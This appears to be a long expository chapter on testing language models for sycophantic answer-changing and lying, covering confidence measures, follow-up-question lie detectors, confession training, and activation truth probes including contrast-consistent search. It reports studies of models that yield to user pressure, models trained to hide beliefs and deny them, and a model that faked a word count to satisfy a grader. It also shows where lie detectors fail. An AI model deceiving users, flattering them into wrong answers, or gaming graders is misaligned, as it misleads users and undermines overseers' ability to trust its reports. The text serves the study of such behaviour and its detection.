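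| Follow-up | Verbalised confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agree | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Dispute and state a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Dispute and state the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user simply asked again, the model's stated confidence fell, but the probability it assigned to its answer's tokens rose. A researcher's conclusion about whether the model had become more confident would therefore depend on which measure they used.

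When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85. The model gave the user's answer while assigning a low probability to its being true, as one would expect if it had yielded without being convinced. Likelihood does not always reveal this. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models that abandoned right answers gave their new, wrong ones an average probability of 0.92. After a challenge, an examiner should therefore ask for P(True) as well as measure the probability of the answer.

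The probe's output rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer and fell when the model gave one up. A measure of truth should not rise because a model repeats an error, so Tran concludes that this probe followed the answer the model kept.

Those figures come from questions Tran had used to fit the probe. A probe can fit such questions so closely that it scores their wrong answers near zero, and then almost any change in the activations raises the score. Tran repeated the test on questions left out of the fitting. The score still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and by less in Llama-3-8B, but the result did not hold for Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4. Tran also did not alter any activations, so even in Qwen2.5-7B the result is only a correlation.

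### Challenging frontier models

Current models still change their answers when challenged, but a single rate can't describe how often a given model does so. Huang and Zhang tested 11 frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with about 760,000 controlled replays. In one part of the study, the models judged whether an act was wrong or acceptable in each of 240 short moral cases. A simulated user then either asserted the opposite verdict with fair confidence or mildly disputed the answer without giving a verdict. These are some of the changes, in percentage points above the control.

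| Model | User asserts the opposite | User disputes without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A model that keeps its answer when told "I think that's wrong" may still adopt any alternative a user names. When the models had to answer yes or no, challenges often pushed them towards "no" regardless of which verdict "no" implied, which is another reason to use both wordings.

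A user's opinion shifted answers about 40 points more where a model's fresh answers were nearly evenly divided than where they always agreed. But even unanimous answers could change. In all 21 fresh conversations about a narrator who cleaned an open wound with water, Sonnet 5 judged the act acceptable, but it switched to "wrong" after the user asserted that verdict. Opus 5's answers did not measurably shift, even on cases where its fresh answers were divided.

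Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to test whether challenging a model's answers made them more or less accurate. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers about 51 points more often than right ones. Under most kinds of challenge, it wrote out a new calculation in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, compared with 15 percent without a challenge. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

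### Telling updating from yielding

To distinguish reasonable updating from yielding to pressure, the examiner keeps the pressure fixed and varies the quality of the argument. For example, if the model answers "11.4 percent", the user insists that the rate was 9 percent, using the same words in each branch of the conversation.

| Reason the user adds | What a reasonable model would do |
|---|---|
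| None | Change rarely |
| The official measure counts income before tax | Change no more than without a reason |
| 38 million of 330 million people were poor | Notice that this gives about 11.5 percent |
| 30 million of 330 million people were poor | Accept the calculation but question the first figure |
| A correction from the Census Bureau, shown in full | Update, or explain why the document seems unreliable |

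If the model changes its answer to 9 percent equally often in every branch, it is giving in to the challenge. A change that occurs only when the reason supports the new figure suggests that the argument is probably influencing the answer.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o, using questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64 percent of the time when other agents merely favoured it, 78 percent when they added irrelevant reasoning, and 87 percent when they gave wrong reasoning specific to the question. Choosing such questions inflates all three figures. Still, irrelevant reasoning added 14 points and specific reasoning only another nine, so the mere appearance of an argument accounted for much of the extra persuasion.

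Keeping the pressure fixed is hard because more insistent wording isn't always more persuasive. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a plain statement of a wrong answer misled five models more than a claim of strong conviction did. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) similarly found that giving a reason swayed models more than saying one was confident.

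Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, estimate both effects with four versions of each scenario: neither evidence nor pressure, evidence alone, pressure alone, and both. Writing Y₀, Yₑ, Yₚ and Yₑₚ for the model's probability in each, with evidence and pressure favouring the same conclusion, they calculate

evidence effect = ½[(Yₑ − Y₀) + (Yₑₚ − Yₚ)]

pressure effect = ½[(Yₚ − Y₀) + (Yₑₚ − Yₑ)].

If the probabilities are 40, 70, 50 and 75 percent, the evidence effect is 27.5 points and the pressure effect 7.5.

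In their tests of small open models, the effects of evidence and pressure depended on the type of question. When Qwen3-8B had to support or oppose a proposition, evidence moved it more than pressure did, but when it had to recommend an action, pressure moved it and evidence had no clear effect. Instructing a model to resist pressure could also give misleading results. With such an instruction, Gemma3-12B followed pressure less on average, but its answers moved more overall because some shifted in the opposite direction. An examiner should record those opposite shifts as reactions to the user, since a model that moves away from whatever the user wants is not stable either.

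Another design has each influence support a different answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) starts with questions a model answers correctly, adds a passage that supports a second answer, and has the user assert a third. In the poverty example, the passage might say 10.5 percent and the user 9 percent. The reply shows whether the model kept its answer, followed the passage or followed the user. The paper scores keeping the first answer as stubbornness, although its passages are deliberately false. That is fair only if the task is to answer from the passage, since a model that knows the real figure may have good reason to reject the passage.

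### Persuasion and ordinary reading

A model may also change its answers without anyone disputing them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after a long task. They measured stated belief by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements. Separately, they measured action by having it choose between actions or tools that each implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

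In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. The reading task gave a model up to 80,000 words of political writing. In the research task, the model searched for material itself. Each cell gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments that relied on facts.

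| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
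| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Debate and persuasion changed far more answers than reading did, but differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. The persuasion tests used moral dilemmas and safety requests, and Geng and colleagues picked requests on which two models had disagreed. The reading tests used 51 political survey questions. The percentages also count every change, including some from ordinary variation between runs.

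Statements and actions did not always change together. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed many more statements than actions, while Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Doing research barely changed GPT-5's stated beliefs but changed about a tenth of its actions. An examiner who only asks questions could therefore miss a change in what the model would do.

Large shifts may be reasonable, because ten rounds of factual argument may contain good reasons to change a view. To test whether specific content mattered in the reading experiments, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Masking had no consistent effect on the shifts, which suggests that the general slant of a text influenced the models more than its specific evidence. However, they matched sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed relevant arguments expressed in other terms.

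### When a model refuses to change

Keeping an answer when challenged doesn't prove belief either, since the model may only be matching its earlier reply. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models advice after they had answered. The models changed their answers in 17 percent of cases when their earlier answer was visible and in 33 percent when it was hidden.

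Huang and Zhang found that models even hold on to answers that researchers write for them. On moral cases where a model's answers varied across fresh conversations, they inserted the model's less common verdict as its previous reply. The model then gave its usual verdict only about half as often as in fresh conversations, and less often still when the inserted reply included a rationale.

Written reasoning can also protect errors. Huang and Zhang showed Sonnet 4.6 worked calculations presented as its own previous answers, some with a mistake in one step. When the user disputed the result, the model was much less likely to abandon a wrong answer that came with a calculation than the same wrong answer alone. It still corrected the faulty calculations in 38 to 57 percent of replies and abandoned the sound ones in 4 to 6 percent. The experiment used 21 groups of problems, and the protection of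 sound calculations was not clear on new problems.

An examiner can use the same technique on a model that keeps answering "11.4 percent" when challenged. In one branch, the examiner hides the earlier answer before challenging it, and in another, replaces it with "9 percent". If the model returns to 11.4 percent in both, it isn't only repeating the transcript.

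## Questioning a model that may be lying

A model that conceals an answer it knows, like the imagined one trained to answer "9 percent", can pass neutral questions and consistency checks and keep to its answer when challenged. Its confidence may not expose it either. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, concealed answers it knew. A classifier using only the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.99 when the false answers were hesitant but 0.68 when they were confident. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using the model's activations stayed near 0.95, though the experiment covered only one model.

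An examiner who can see only the text can also look for side effects of the lie in the rest of the conversation, or give the model a separate chance to admit it.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that has just lied will answer unrelated questions differently. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. Unlike MASK's definition, theirs doesn't require an intention to be believed.

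The examiner asks the model 48 yes-or-no questions, each in a separate branch of the conversation that starts just after the suspected lie, and records the answers. Of the 48 questions, 24 mention lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no right answer. One of these asks the model to pick randomly between yes and no, and another is in an invented language.

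The answers go into a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. With xᵢ equal to 1 if the model answers "yes" to question i and 0 if it answers "no",

logit P(lie) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈.

The researchers fit b and the weights to examples whose labels they know. A positive weight means that a "yes" answer counts as evidence of lying. The examiner doesn't need to know the true answer to the original question or see the model's activations.

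Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers from GPT-3.5 by telling it either to lie or to be honest. They fitted the detector on 70 percent of these examples, then applied it to other lies and other models without refitting it.

| What the detector was tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new categories of question | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
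| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-played situations that reward lying, such as selling a sickly breed of dog | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Replacing each yes-or-no answer with the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" improved most results and raised the last one to 0.74. Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain why the ambiguous questions worked across different models. They also warned that some tests would have needed a different threshold for calling an answer a lie, and that finding it takes labelled examples. A detector can have a high AUC despite this problem, because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers.

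### How the method fared later

All those models are now obsolete, and later tests have been much less favourable. In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told because of a prompt or their training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that both unrelated questions and activation probes performed near chance in many of its settings.

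Bad labels may explain part of this. One setting in Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered correctly when the user seemed harmless. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with 34 percent of the labels on supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 13 percent of the labels on its honest answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but no detector could do well on labels with so many errors.

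A model trained to make a false statement may not be lying when it makes it, because it may have come to believe the statement or may repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden belief and then deny it in their replies. One such model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but claims to have no information if the user asks whether it knows her gender. To test whether the models with hidden beliefs about gender had only memorised this behaviour, the researchers gave them new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a similar model from Liars' Bench.

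Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the detector with 50 unrelated questions, refitted it for each model and set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary replies. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't. The median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50, or chance, on the trained liars. The two models that the trained liars were built from had lower scores on instructed lies, 0.76 and 0.80, so the drop may be smaller than the difference between the medians.

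They also tried asking "Did you lie in the last message?" and applying a probe to the activations at the model's yes or no. This did better on the trained liars, with a median of 0.65. The best detector, at 0.82, was another language model that read the liars' reasoning as well as their replies. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, and this gave it an advantage.

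### Lying, or an instruction to lie

The original detector was trained only on lies the model had been instructed to tell, so it may detect the effects of the instruction instead of the lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found evidence of this themselves. The detector's output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its later replies. The detector raised a false alarm when they instructed the model to lie but gave it no question to lie about. It also missed lies when the model had been told to be truthful in all its replies after the lie. When they replaced a truthful model's answers with false ones, the detector did not flag them.

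One of the paper's examples is harder to interpret. After the model lied, the researchers gave it one of two almost identical instructions to answer truthfully from then on. The detector estimated a 76 percent chance that the model would keep lying after the first instruction and a 17 percent chance after the second. The model actually lied 1 percent of the time after the first and 28 percent after the second. The paper presents this as a success, so one pair of figures is presumably swapped.

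Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the detector also worked on models that were trained to lie and received no instruction to do so. But they had trained those models on dialogues in which a speaker called "Assistant 2" always lied, and they got the models to lie by prompting them to speak as Assistant 2. The name could have the same effect as an instruction. Their better evidence is that the detector also detected lying by models told to lie about only one topic. But in that test the factual questions alone gave an AUC of only 0.68, which suggests that those questions mainly detect models that keep lying about everything.

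The detector therefore seems to measure mostly whether a model will keep lying. That could help expose a scam bot told to deceive its victims throughout, but it is less useful against a model that tells one lie among many honest answers. Cooney and colleagues tested such a case by instructing an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender and otherwise answer normally. Even with an instructed lie, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, perhaps because its training examples included some models told to lie and then confess, and others told to lie and then deny it. With that mix, it couldn't succeed just by predicting the next answer.

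Even a detector that avoided this confusion might respond to different things in different liars. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door, as if it needed the toilet, because whining has led to play in the garden before. The dog misleads its owner but may have no idea what the owner believes. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. An examiner can run a similar test with the poverty rate by telling the model, in one branch, that the reader of its press release has the Census Bureau's table open. A model that is trying to mislead the reader has a reason to change its approach, while a conditioned response would probably stay the same.

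### Asking whether the model lied

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it lied. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked it "Did you just lie?", but the method works better with newer models. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) quoted Claude models' statements back to them in a separate conversation and asked whether the statements contained falsehoods. The average AUC over five settings was 0.82, or 0.88 after extra training on unrelated examples of honesty. Quoting the transcript generally worked better than adding the question to the end of the original conversation.

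Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, likewise found that models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at judging whether they themselves had. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. The researchers then trained Gemma models to answer the question correctly. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. For example, a detector trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. They concluded that the models had learned the surface features of each kind of lie. But about a quarter of the labels had changed during checking, so the detectors may also have learned from errors.

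Researchers planted or prompted most of the lies in these studies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used lies that came from a developer's ordinary training. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. When asked to classify their own answers, the same models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

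This suggests that a model trained to avoid a statement may still recognise the falsehood it tells instead. But judging a quoted statement is largely fact-checking. The model can check a lie about the poverty rate against what it learned in training, but it may have learned no such fact about its own aims, and it may conceal them again. Wang and colleagues got much lower scores for a model trained to hide a goal, though they weren't sure how well the model knew that goal.

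An admission can also be false. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show, such as inventing citations. It confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5 percent. An examiner should therefore ask the same questions of a comparable model that doesn't have the suspected behaviour.

### Training a model to confess

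A model may have learned to deny its lies because admitting them would have lowered its reward in training. To try to remove this incentive, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the report for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

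In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, apparently to satisfy a grader, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them.

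Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke an instruction half the time, it would have left 8.8 percent of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept because it trained the model only on a small scale.

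A confession reports whether the model followed its instructions, not whether it believed its answer. If a campaign office asks for a press release that puts the poverty rate below 5 percent, a model that writes one has followed its instructions, even if it believes the rate is higher. An examiner would need to ask specifically which claims in the answer, if any, the model believes are false.

The reward also depends on a judge that can tell a good confession from a bad one. A critic of the method points out in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* that a report that an answer is fine is as hard to verify as the answer itself. The judge can check a specific admission, but to verify a denial it may have to look for every possible fault. Training may therefore teach a model to admit whatever the judge could find, but the judge probably couldn't find the most serious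 lies.

### How often an alarm is right

If lies are rare, most of the answers that even a good lie detector flags may be honest. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are lies, and a detector catches 90 percent of lies but also flags 5 percent of honest answers. Among 10,000 answers, it would flag 180 of the 200 lies and 490 of the 9,800 honest answers. Only 180 of the 670 flagged answers, or about 27 percent, would be lies.

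In general, if r is the share of answers that are lies, t the share of lies caught and f the share of honest answers flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

r · t / (r · t + (1 − r) · f).

The table keeps t at 90 percent.

| Share of answers that are lies | Alarms that are right, f = 5% | Alarms that are right, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
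| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The detector in the example has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, higher than any of the medians Cooney and colleagues report for trained liars. Neither balanced accuracy nor AUC depends on how common lies are, so an examiner can't judge from a published score alone how much to trust an alarm. He needs an estimate of r for the model and situation he is testing, and a false-alarm rate measured on honest answers of the same kind.

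The same detector is more useful for clearing answers. Of the 9,330 answers it doesn't flag, 20 are lies, so the chance that an unflagged answer is a lie falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. This holds only if the detector catches 90 percent of the lies, and a threshold set using lies a model was instructed to tell may catch far fewer of the lies it was trained to tell.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 27 to 87 percent if the examiner counted only answers that both detectors flagged. But this assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. They probably aren't if both detectors rely on follow-up questions to the same model, because whatever led the model to answer the first set like a liar may also affect its answers to the second.

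## Comparing the answer with a probe of the internal state

Follow-up questions only produce more statements from the same model. Examiners who can run the model themselves can also look at its activations. They train a probe to predict from the activations whether a statement is true, check that the probe works on new statements, and compare its predictions with the model's answers.

### Fitting the probe

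He starts with several hundred statements that he can check and that the model probably knows about. Half the statements on each topic should be true, and negations should be equally common among the true and the false ones. For the poverty rate in 2020, a balanced group of four would be:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | The rate was above 5 percent | The rate was not above 20 percent |
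| False | The rate was above 20 percent | The rate was not above 5 percent |

If most of the false statements contained "not", the probe could score well just by detecting that word.

The examiner runs the model on each statement and saves the activations at one layer and one token. Most researchers use the last token, because attention only carries information forwards, so earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement. The examiner has to find the best layer by trial. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which the middle layers of small models were the most predictive. Their probe classified clear truths and falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy using layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. An examiner who tries every layer should measure the best layer's accuracy again on new statements, because the highest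 of 32 scores is partly due to chance.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression, like the detector built on unrelated questions, but its inputs are activations instead of answers. If a is the list of activations,

P(true | a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where w·a is the weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction in activation space, which is the candidate truth direction.

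### Checking the probe

A high score on the statements used to fit the probe is no evidence of anything. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and with that many weights a probe can fit almost any labels on 400 statements, including random ones. The examiner should shuffle the labels, fit the probe again and test it on statements he left out. The probe should be right about half the time. If he gives all paraphrases of a fact the same shuffled label and the probe still scores well above 50 percent, paraphrases of the same fact are probably in both the statements used for fitting and those left out.

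The investigator should also leave whole topics out of the probe's training data, for instance by fitting the probe to statements about cities and animals and testing it on economic statistics. It is also useful to compare the probe's output with the probability the model assigns to the statement's words, because true sentences are often likely ones and the probe may be detecting likelihood rather than truth.

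Negations need a test of their own. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measured whether a probe gives opposite verdicts on opposite statements. If it gives them probabilities p and q, a simple form of their contradiction index is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 for two opposite statements give a contradiction score of 0.77, which is strong, while 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. The researchers also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the results in models whose activations had separated the opposite statements well, which suggests that the probes had relied on the negation and not merely on an extra word. Their statements contrasted harmful claims with acceptable ones, so the probes may have detected offensiveness instead of truth, but an examiner can use the same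 control with factual statements.

### Comparing verdicts item by item

Once the probe has passed these checks, the examiner asks the model neutral questions about new propositions and applies the probe to the same ones. He should compare the results for each proposition, since two methods with similar overall accuracy can be wrong about different propositions.

Suppose the model answers 95 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the probe is right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent. The two then disagree on 140 questions. Only the probe is wrong on 95 of these, about two-thirds, and only the model is wrong on the other 45. An examiner who treated every disagreement as a lie would count 140 lies, even if the model had answered every question as well as it could.

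Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, divide the cases in which a probe does better than the model's answers into three classes.

| Class | What happens | Example: was the rate above 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure | The model gives "no" 95 percent, and the probe gives "yes" 55 percent |
| Deception | The answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right | The model gives "no" 95 percent, and the probe gives "yes" 97 percent |
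| Heterogeneity | Each method does better on different questions | The probe does better on economics, and the answers do better on geography |

Liu and colleagues take the name "deception" from earlier research and don't claim that a model in this class intends to mislead anyone. Heterogeneity is a pattern over many questions, so a single disagreement isn't enough to diagnose it.

They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on search queries (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They also combined the two methods by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. These are the accuracies for GPT-J.

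| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model did no better than guessing on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have improved its answers. Much of the apparent deception on CREAK may therefore be due to a badly worded prompt.

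The comparison also favours the probe because it is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the correct answers too, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Much of the probe's original advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions.

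### Why disagreement doesn't show lying

Even if the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may have made an honest mistake. Its activations can contain information that the computation producing the answer failed to use, much as someone can have read a fact and be unable to recall it when asked. Accordingly, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception, scores a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. It can also count a true statement as deceptive if the model frames it to create a false impression, a kind of deception that a comparison with a truth probe would miss.

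The probe may also have detected a belief that is not the model's own. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

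A disagreement between the answer and the probe is better evidence of lying if both are confident, if it persists when the examiner rewords the proposition, and if it appears only when the model has a reason to mislead. If the probe's result is the same in the neutral conversation and the campaign conversation but the answer changes, an error in the probe can't by itself explain the change.

### Contrast-consistent search

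Fitting a probe in the usual way requires statements whose truth the examiner already knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and record the activations for each.
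2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Find a linear probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

   [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

4. Answer "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss penalises the two probabilities if they don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither is near 0. Probabilities of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0, two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and two of 0.9 have a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

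The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, so their scores couldn't fall below 50 percent, and in effect they used the labels at this last step. They suggest that conjunctions could be used to identify the "true" end without labels.

Over ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to encourage false answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that CCS can stay accurate when a model's answers become less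 accurate, but the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA because the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models.

#### A random word can satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. Suppose we add "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. One probe follows the truth, and another answers "yes" whenever the question contains "Banana" and "no" whenever it contains "Shed". Both probes can achieve the lowest possible loss.

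| Question | Correct answer | Added word | Truth probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Was the poverty rate above 5 percent? | Yes | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Venezuela in Asia? | No | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every cell the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0 for both probes. The word probe answers only half the questions correctly, but minimizing the loss does not favor the other probe.

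Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment because the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature or that fitting will find it. They added the two words to film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the researchers instead inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", CCS learned Alice's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, so her opinion was some evidence about the review. But the activations still separated positive reviews from negative ones, though less prominently, and CCS did not find that separation.

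"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" concludes that unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search (CCS) find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. In support, it cites a calculation, based on Burns and colleagues' results, showing that taking the main direction of difference between the paired texts works about 97 to 98 percent as well as CCS, without using the CCS loss. Truth may often be the most prominent difference between carefully matched texts, but an examiner can't assume this about a conversation in which a user has just expressed an opinion.

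### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Herrmann and Levinstein had tested both kinds of probe in earlier work. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell, who reported that probes fitted with labels were accurate, had used statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt the probes and tested them on negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

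Their CCS probes for LLaMA-30B had a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 percent, where 50 was the lowest score possible. Some of the non-linear probes had apparently learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation. Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this, but it only removes a difference in the average, and a non-linear probe can use other differences.

Better data might repair these failures, but it wouldn't fully answer the two philosophers' objection that neither accuracy on settled facts nor coherence can single out truth. Their argument about coherence is short. For any statement A and any property F,

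P(A is true and has F) + P(A is false or lacks F) = 1.

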